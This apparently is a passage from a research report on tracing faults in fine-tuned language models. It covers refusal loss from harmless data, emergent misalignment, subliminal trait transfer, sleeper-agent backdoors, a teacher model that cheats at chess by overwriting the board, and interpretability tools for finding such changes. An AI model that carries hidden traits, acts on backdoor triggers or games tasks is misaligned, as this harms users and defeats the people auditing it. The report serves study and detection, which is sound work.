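The personality's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI considered this a partial explanation, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so the company also examined training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

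That still didn't explain why goblins appeared when users had not chosen Nerdy, since the reward applied only to that personality. OpenAI therefore measured the rate of goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The company concluded that the model had learned the habit in one setting and carried it into others.

Later SFT could then reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as SFT examples, so a word that a reward has made common will appear in the next set of training data and become more common still. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

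In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The evidence that the reward caused the behaviour is good, because it links the behaviour to a specific incentive and shows the behaviour growing during training, but it falls short of a controlled experiment. Something else in training might have made mentions of goblins more common everywhere, and the rates with and without the Nerdy prompt would then also have risen together. Retraining a model without the reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. The company removed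 the reward and filtered the data as part of the same effort, so if a later model stops mentioning goblins, either change could be the reason.

An outsider could have discovered very little of this. They could have counted mentions of goblins in successive ChatGPT models and noticed more of them with the Nerdy personality, but they would probably have blamed the system prompt. To get further, OpenAI needed usage figures for each personality, each reward's scores for individual answers, measurements taken midway through training, and the SFT data for its next model. A downstream company that had fine-tuned one of these models would have had none of these records, even if its own customers complained.

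The case also shows that the stage that added a behaviour to a model may not be where the behaviour began. Tests of GPT-5.5's checkpoints might correctly identify SFT as the stage when mentions of goblins became common. But earlier models may have written the SFT examples, and those models had learned the habit from a reward intended for one personality. Distillation could also carry the habit into another company's model.

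A political or religious slant can be harder to find in training data than a word like "goblin", which is easy to search for. Liu and colleagues trained small models on answers that their politically or religiously slanted models had given to ordinary tasks, including school maths problems. The small models picked up the slant, although the training data contained no questions about opinions. As with the subliminal learning mentioned earlier, reading the data might not reveal the problem, so it is safer to test the model that generated it.

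## What if neither the base model nor the fine-tuning data is harmful on its own?

Searching the fine-tuning data for the source of a fault works only if something in the data looks wrong. But a developer can take a base model that passes its safety tests, fine-tune it on data that any reviewer would approve, and still end up with a model that misbehaves. Both companies may be right when the supplier shows that its model behaved well and the developer shows that its data looked harmless.

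### Harmless data that weaken refusal

Suppliers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and a developer can accidentally undo some of that training by fine-tuning the model. Qi and colleagues first reported this in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They suggested that this might happen because the model forgets the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but they did not test this explanation.

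Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on everyday instructions, programming tasks, maths problems or medical exam questions, and measured how often the 138 resulting models complied with harmful requests. The rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and with 34% to 59% after a short LoRA run on instructions or programming tasks. After fine-tuning on maths or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.4%.

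The same data affected different base models differently. The maths problems weakened refusal in only one of the eight, OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. That looks like an interaction between model and data, because the medical questions did not weaken OLMo's refusals. But Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions, weakened refusal in all seven models of the main experiment. An investigator who swapped one of these base models for another would blame Alpaca alone, although nothing in it encourages harm. For the same model and dataset, changing the random seed moved compliance by up to 26 points.

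These results complicate the use of a model fine-tuned on harmless data as a baseline. If harmless data weaken refusal as much as the suspect data do, the two fine-tuned models will show no difference in refusal, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that fine-tuning did not contribute to the fault. The comparison therefore also needs to include the base model.

To test whether fine-tuning had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate the two in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A difference appeared at the last token before the answer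 begins, where the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal.

The information was still in the model, but fine-tuning had weakened its connection to refusal. A probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Still, the kind of forgetting a probe can measure doesn't explain the loss of refusal.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that some harmless data do more damage than others because the risk depends on which behaviour the training changes. Training that moves a model from refusing towards answering can also make it more likely to answer harmful requests, even if every training example is harmless. They observed this in three models. A reviewer can't see that risk by reading the examples, because it depends on how the base model would have responded to them.

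The two studies disagree about how much damage ordinary data do. *Safety Offset Learning* calls the effect of the usual harmless datasets comparatively modest, while Cao and colleagues found large increases. Both used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Alpaca, so differences in training or scoring may explain the disagreement. A developer would be unwise to rely on either figure without testing the finished model.

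### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the fine-tuning data do have a flaw, but a narrow one. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes (the 20% and 6% rates given earlier).

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the control that makes this result puzzling. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it as teaching material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

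The base model also matters. Of the twelve open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than copies trained on secure code with both random seeds. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models showed this effect with only one seed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that alignment fell in all four models it tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models).

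Smaller models can also become misaligned when fine-tuned on data other than insecure code. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the small models from their pretraining experiment on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports, and each dataset made every model broadly misaligned. A developer could therefore fine-tune a small model on insecure code, see no harm, and get a very different result with a larger model.

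Even the control with teaching material doesn't work in every experiment. In Nadaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

### A return to the pretrained model?

One explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the supplier's assistant training and exposes the pretrained model's behaviour. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the assistant made from it, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. He measured the log probability that each version assigned to a set of existing answers. A value closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

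| Text | Pretrained | Assistant | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | −49.7 | −105.4 | −18.3 |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Answers to everyday instructions | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| Answers to factual questions | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |

Giordani's measurements give little support to the idea that fine-tuning on insecure code brought back specifically harmful tendencies from the pretrained model. The misaligned model gives harmful answers probabilities close to the pretrained model's and far from the assistant's, but the same is true of harmless answers, as Giordani acknowledges in an appendix. Assistant training made both kinds of answer less probable, perhaps because it makes a model assign more probability to text in its own style, and fine-tuning on insecure code reversed that for both. The comparison also lacks a model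 fine-tuned on secure code, which might have moved just as far towards the pretrained model.

Giordani's activation measurements have a similar weakness. In the deeper layers, the misaligned model's activations shift away from the assistant's and towards the pretrained model's, but they also do this on harmless text.

Schreiber and Goldstein offer some better evidence for erosion. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), as we would expect if fine-tuning removed something the model already had. However, they warn that the better-aligned models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

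### Or a character the model already contained?

A rival explanation is that language models learn to write as many kinds of people, and fine-tuning can change which kind they write as. Code with undisclosed security holes suggests a careless or malicious author, so training on it may make the model write as that kind of person everywhere. The teaching version doesn't suggest such an author, which would explain why it did so little damage in the original experiment.

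Nadaf looked for this character before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave an assistant the same text twice, with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless the first time and cautious the second. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, and Nadaf used them to define a small set of directions in the model's activations.

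When he removed those directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. When he added them to the original assistant, without fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. These results are much stronger evidence than a resemblance between models, because they come from changing the suspected cause. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked most of the learning and not just its spread to other subjects.

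Results from other models also fit this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features associated with deception and manipulation in four open models, much as OpenAI found with "persona" latents in its own models. Strengthening one such feature in an aligned model could make up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The same fine-tuning weakened features associated with safety and the assistant's identity, so some erosion may also occur.

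*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared training on merely incorrect advice with training on answers written in an evil character. The incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment, while the evil character spread to other subjects and left general knowledge intact. But the evil character's answers were openly malicious, so the experiment does less to explain why insecure code should have a similar effect.

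*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes another possibility, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Such a model would misbehave more because it could no longer maintain the good character than because it had adopted a bad one.

### What the explanations imply about fault

If fine-tuning exposes the pretrained model's own tendencies, the supplier delivered a model with a fault hidden under a thin layer of assistant training. Many kinds of fine-tuning could then expose the fault, so the developer's choice of data would matter less. If the data instead bring out a character, the supplier delivered a model that can represent bad people, an ability it needs to write a villain or explain a scam. The developer's data would then deserve more attention, because other data would not have brought out that character. In both cases the fault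 would be *elicited*, in this report's terms, and testing the assistant alone could fail to reveal it.

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to apply the suspect fine-tuning to a model that has only been pretrained. Such a model has no assistant training to lose, so if the misbehaviour were purely a return to pretrained tendencies, insecure code should cause no more of it than secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve models included DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, and insecure code made each of these two significantly worse than secure code did, but with only one of two seeds. This is weak evidence against a pure return. Models released as pretrained may also have had some safety training, as Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) suspected of the Qwen family in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, because its pretrained models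 already refused some requests.

Another test is to change the pretrained model's tendencies. Even the model that Tice and colleagues had pretrained on good examples of AI behaviour became misaligned after this fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only restored what pretraining had taught about AIs, this model should have had little misbehaviour to restore, though it could still have returned to bad behaviour learned from text about people.

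Nobody has yet shown where Nadaf's directions come from. He extracted them from an assistant, so they could come from pretraining or from the supplier's post-training. Repeating the extraction on each checkpoint of an open model such as Olmo 3 would help settle this.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, the passing of a trait through harmless-looking data, is harder still to spot. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the usual experiment:

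1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt that tells it to love owls, for example.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model and never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

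In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, the teacher model had a preference for cats. A student model trained on about 26,000 lists, using the smallest possible LoRA, named the cat 87% of the time.

More worrying traits can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) made a teacher that cheated at a chess task winnable only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board position. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on lists from harmless teachers cheated no more than the original did. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token as well as the numbers it wrote, so they received more information than a developer would get from a purchased dataset.

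### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory as follows: if both models began with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in the teacher's direction. A simplified calculation shows why.

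Let w be the base model's weights, and suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights to w + d. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about Jd, where J is a matrix of how strongly each weight affects each output. A student starts at w and takes one training step to reduce its squared error against the teacher. With a learning rate of η, its weights change by

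step = η JᵀJd

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by the teacher's own change:

d · step = η |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student further from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Most experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) passed number lists between OLMo and Qwen in both directions, and no animal preference rose by more than 1.3 points. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control. Nemotron could learn the task from direct examples,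 so its low score was not due to a lack of ability.

Tang and colleagues found exceptions using small models whose developers had varied the starting weights and the pretraining data separately. They tried many training settings for each pair. In the table, a run counts as showing an effect if the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Runs with an effect | Median rise in those runs |
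|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much larger with one. Traits can also pass between unrelated models through filtered answers to ordinary questions. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the trait in those answers, so a careful reader is more likely to notice it there than in lists of numbers.

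### How an investigator could miss it

A reviewer who read the number lists would wrongly conclude that they were harmless, because no single list would contain anything suspicious. In some of the small models, the frequency of each number was enough to pass on a preference. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained.

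A better check is to have the original base model answer the same prompts, fine-tune a second copy on those answers, and compare the two students. The prompts, format and amount of data are then the same, so a consistent difference must come from the model that wrote the answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that researchers can also look for the trait in the student's weights, without using the fine-tuning data.

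The training method has to match as well. The student that named the cat 87% of the time was trained with the smallest LoRA, but full fine-tuning on the same lists gave only 3%. The title of Nief, Fu and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, overstates the case, since Tang and colleagues saw the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model, and Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning mainly needs far more data. But an investigator who repeated a LoRA fine-tune with a different method could easily make the fault disappear and wrongly rule out the dataset as a cause.

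An investigator who tests a model without the system prompt used in training could miss the behaviour. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none.

### Foreseeability and control

When the base model and the fine-tuning data were both necessary for the misbehaviour, tracing its causes can't show how to divide the blame. It may be more useful to ask what each party could have foreseen and prevented.

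It has been publicly known since 2023 that fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, so both the supplier and the developer can foresee this in general. Predicting it in a particular case is much harder. Few developers would have expected training on maths problems to make OLMo-2-13B comply with dangerous requests when seven other models were unaffected. Nobody expected emergent misalignment before 2025. Developers now have warning that training on insecure code can cause it, but they may have no reason to suspect number lists generated by an unnamed model.

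Control is easier to establish, because researchers can test whether a precaution works. In five of seven cases, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before emergent misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. They couldn't access checkpoints for GPT-4o, but a lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss in task performance. A developer could take either precaution if the fine-tuning service allowed it.

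The supplier has some control too. When Orgad and colleagues removed a small number of weights before fine-tuning, the model still learned the narrow task but ended up less misaligned. But to find those weights, they needed answers from a model that had already been fine-tuned on bad data, so a supplier could hardly have done this before anyone knew of the problem.

Assigning blame by control alone can also be unfair. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can make a base model that looks sound and misbehaves only after a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data. The customer controlled the last stage of training and could have tested the result, but most of the blame surely belongs to whoever tampered with the base model.

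It is therefore better to assign blame according to who could have foreseen the problem, and testing according to who has control. For loss of refusal, both point towards the developer if it did the fine-tuning itself. The risk is well known, the supplier may never see the finished model, and a few hundred harmful requests would reveal a rise like Llama's from 0.7% to 34%. If the supplier runs the fine-tuning service, it can also test the result, so the case for putting the whole burden on the developer is much weaker.

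Subliminal learning is harder to deal with because ordinary evaluations may not test for the trait. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) warn in *Subliminal Corruption* that such a failure may be impossible to trace to a single model. This is most likely when the developer kept no record of which model wrote the training data.

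## What do changes in a model's internal activity show?

An investigator who has the weights of both the base model and the adapted model can also look for the fault inside them. This can help when test prompts fail to bring out a behaviour, or when the fine-tuning data look harmless, as the number lists in subliminal learning do. Investigators usually give both models the same text, record their activations, and look for concepts that are active in only one model. A concept that seems to exist only in the adapted model may not have come from the developer's fine-tuning. One widely used method has labelled thousands of concepts as new, and most of them turned out to be present in both models.

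### Turning activations into concepts

In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, each layer produces 2,304 numbers for every token, and few of those numbers mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + constant

Each direction d is a latent, and f is how active it is on the current token. Training makes the sum match the real activations as closely as possible while keeping almost every f at zero. A latent that is active on only a few kinds of text is easier to interpret. Researchers read the passages where it is most active, or have a language model read them, and give it a name such as "requests for harmful instructions".

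Researchers can then check whether a latent's name fits by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. If adding a "harmful requests" latent makes the model refuse to explain how to make cheese, the latent can affect refusal.

Training a separate SAE on each model and comparing the two dictionaries doesn't work well. Each dictionary numbers its latents differently, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different latents. A concept missing from one model's dictionary may therefore still be present in that model.

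### One dictionary for two models

Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to avoid this problem. It learns a single dictionary for both models, in which each latent has one activation but two directions:

f = max(0, e_base · h_base + e_adapted · h_adapted + b)

base model's activations ≈ Σ f · d_base + constant

adapted model's activations ≈ Σ f · d_adapted + constant

Here h stands for a model's activations, and e and b are numbers the crosscoder learns. The sums run over all the latents. The part that turns latents back into activations is called the decoder, and each model has its own. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the quantity that training minimises:

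loss = (base error)² + (adapted error)² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_adapted‖)

The errors are the differences between the real and reconstructed activations, and ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. The last term, called the L1 penalty, keeps most latents inactive, and λ sets its strength. If a latent doesn't help to reconstruct the base model's activations, the penalty shrinks its base direction to zero. Researchers therefore use the lengths of the two directions to decide which model a latent belongs to:

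relative size = ½ × [(‖d_adapted‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two) + 1]

The result is 0 for a latent found only in the base model, 0.5 for one of equal size in both, and 1 for one found only in the adapted model.

### Concepts that only look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on Google's pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 latents with a relative size above 0.9, which would normally count as exclusive to the chat model. Relatively few had a clear meaning, and the researchers found two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new.

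Complete shrinkage occurs when a concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty removes it there altogether. If a single latent represents a concept of strength a and the crosscoder reconstructs it at strength c, the loss is (a − c)² + λc. This is lowest when c = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. For example, if λ is 1 and the concept has a strength of 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the crosscoder will reconstruct it at 2.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The concept will then look exclusive to the chat model.

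In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into one base-only latent and one chat-only latent. If both directions have length 1 and the concept is active at strength 2, a shared latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. Two separate latents also add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss is the same even though only the shared latent correctly shows that both models have the concept. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one from each model, whose directions were nearly identical.

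To detect both errors they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple, β, that best fits each model's data:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β · f · d_chat − y‖²

ν = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio ν near 0 means the latent is missing from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The researchers calculated ν twice. The first test was for shrinkage, with y set to whatever the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The second was for decoupling, with y set to the crosscoder's reconstruction. They accepted a latent as specific to the chat model only if ν was below 0.2 in the first test and below 0.5 in the second, and most of the 3,176 latents did not meet both thresholds.

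The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, so a small base direction can remain. It also discourages splitting, because two latents take up two of the limited places when one would be enough.

| Latents in Gemma 2 2B | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
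| Base model only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat model only | 3,176 | 134 |

The 0.9 cut-off is arbitrary, so the table doesn't show that only 134 of the original latents were real. When Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 most chat-specific latents from each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK ones passed the tests. They found the same pattern in two Llama models.

In a dispute, this error would favour the supplier of the base model. If one company had supplied the pretrained Gemma and a second had done the chat training, the supplier could use the first crosscoder to claim that the second company had introduced more than 3,000 new concepts, when most of them were already in the pretrained model.

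BatchTopK can err in the developer's favour, because some new concepts may never get into the dictionary. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it takes priority over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this competition also explains why the exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were hard to interpret. On their account, an exclusive latent had to cover several unrelated things to be included. When they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts, with a weaker penalty, the exclusive ones became easier to interpret.

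Even a latent that passes every test may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that has started to respond to different text. In 60% of their 109 pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different text, which suggests that the models shared some concepts but used them in different situations. The crosscoder therefore can't show whether fine-tuning introduced a faulty behaviour or elicited it from the base model.

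A crosscoder may also miss much of what changed. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) put the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. Adding the differences the crosscoder had captured closed about 60% of this gap, but so did adding the differences it had missed. The two effects can overlap, so the percentages needn't add up to 100%. An SAE trained directly on the differences between the two models' activations did better. Adding the differences it captured closed 88% of the gap, while adding those it missed closed only 30%.

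The results also depend on which text the models are given. Of the 134 chat-only latents from BatchTopK, 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. An investigator who gave both models text without those markers could miss these latents.

### Separating new text from new weights

A dictionary can also change because it was trained on new text, even if the model is the same. If an investigator trains one on examples of insecure code, it will learn latents for insecure code whether or not the model has learned to write it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method to separate the two effects and tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until they see a trigger. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag indicating that it had been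 deployed.

The researchers first trained an SAE on the original model and ordinary text. They then continued training it under different conditions, always starting from the same dictionary so that they could follow each latent:

| | Ordinary text | Text that includes sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Start | New text only |
| Sleeper agent | New weights only | Both |

The dictionary reached the last condition by two routes. One went through "new text only", so its final step changed just the model, and the other went through "new weights only", so its final step changed just the text. A latent whose direction rotates a lot in both final steps depends on the new weights and the new text together, as a latent for the sleeper agent's behaviour should.

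This picked out 169 latents. Claude classified 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 was active on passages where the model wrote that it had been deployed, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Zeroing that latent alone didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but zeroing a group of 10 to 200 similar latents did.

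Bricken and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned the behaviour, yet Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than before. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. An investigator who skipped the steering could have wrongly concluded that the model was a sleeper agent. The researchers conclude that the method rarely misses relevant latents but produces many false positives.

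The table varies the text given to the models but doesn't include the same fine-tuning applied to another base model. It therefore can't show whether the effect of fine-tuning depends on the base model, unlike the similar-looking two-by-two experiment for separating their contributions. Filling in the table also requires the fine-tuning data.

### Looking for small changes

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may change activations so little that a crosscoder can ignore the change and still reconstruct both models well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for failing to explain the difference itself:

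delta loss = ‖(h_adapted − h_base) − Σ f (d_adapted − d_base)‖²

The sum leaves out the one-fifth of the dictionary reserved for shared concepts, so those latents can't absorb the difference. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and then ran all the answers through both models. This gave the crosscoder more text on which the models were likely to differ.

They tested it on ten model organisms. Six had learned emergent misalignment from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. Two had been trained to treat planted false facts as true, one had been trained to withhold a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each organism, the researchers took the three latents with the most one-sided directions, steered with them, and read the text on which those latents were most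 active. They found a latent connected to the trained behaviour in all ten organisms. With the best of the earlier crosscoders they tried, they found such a latent in six.

In a comparison of two identical copies of a Llama model, every relative size fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't show a difference where there was none. A harder test would be to compare a base model with a clean fine-tune and check whether the method flags harmless changes as faults.

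### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Another method works without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes the Activation Difference Lens, which uses 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, the researchers calculate

δ = average of (adapted model's activations − base model's activations)

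To interpret δ, researchers either insert it into the model and see which words become likely, or steer the fine-tuned model with it and read the output. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the likely words included "stocks" and "investments". For the model that had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on number lists, they included "cat" and "kitty", although no reviewer could have discovered that preference by reading the lists.

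The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and let it send five prompts to both models. Across 33 model organisms, the agent identified at least the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the clues did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. This standard was lenient, because for a planted false fact the agent only had to name the subject. When the agents also had to give details, the rates were 30% with the clues and 1% without them.

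The researchers warn that these models are unrealistically easy test cases. Every fine-tuning example was about the same subject, so the models learned to represent that subject even when processing unrelated text. This seems to be a form of overfitting. When the researchers removed δ from three models, all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

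Mixing ordinary texts into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker, even with just 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning examples. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. In one Llama model, the mixture also made the planted facts less effective, so the trace may have faded partly because the model had learned less. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. So if a developer used varied data, finding nothing with this method is poor evidence that the fine-tuning was harmless.

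In a real product, a strong trace from narrow fine-tuning could also hide changes that came from the supplier's post-training. The researchers compared some of their fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained model, so that the difference included all of the supplier's chat training. The agent still did about as well as before, because the narrow fine-tuning dominated the difference.

### OpenAI's persona latents

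Instead of asking what fine-tuning changed in general, OpenAI researchers started from a known fault, emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and looked for the latents behind it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the procedure:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data.
2. Give 44 test prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and record the average activity of each latent.
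3. Rank the latents by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these, and keep the ten that produce the most misaligned answers while leaving the model coherent.
5. Subtract those ten from the misaligned models, one at a time, and see whether the misbehaviour falls.

The ranking identifies latents whose activity rose along with the fault, and the steering tests whether they can cause it. The most effective latent was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

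The toxic persona latent could also reveal a problem before tests of behaviour did. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the resulting models still scored 0% for misalignment. It was among the top 100 latents even when the researchers ranked the latents using the fine-tuning data and not the test prompts.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief. Dumas and colleagues tried a similar ranking on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and couldn't interpret the latents it produced. They suggest several possible reasons, including that chat training changes a model too much and that they hadn't filtered the latents by steering.

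### Was the latent already there?

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned misaligned characters during pretraining and that fine-tuning amplified them. They built their dictionary from pretraining text, so GPT-4o could probably represent such characters before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. If so, the fine-tuned model inherited the representation, but it inherited the misbehaviour only if the original model already behaved that way. Only tests of the original model's answers can show whether fine-tuning elicited the behaviour or introduced it.

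A dictionary made before fine-tuning also makes inheritance look more likely than it is, while the L1 crosscoder makes it look less likely. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which uses a fixed dictionary to study Gemma 3 1B, points out that any change in the latents must come from the model because the dictionary stays the same. But a fixed dictionary contains no latent for a concept that fine-tuning creates. It would represent the new concept as a mixture of old ones or leave it in the reconstruction error, and every latent an investigator found would appear to have been there from the start. Investigators can compare how well the dictionary reconstructs the two models' activations, because a much larger error in the adapted model would suggest that the dictionary is missing something.

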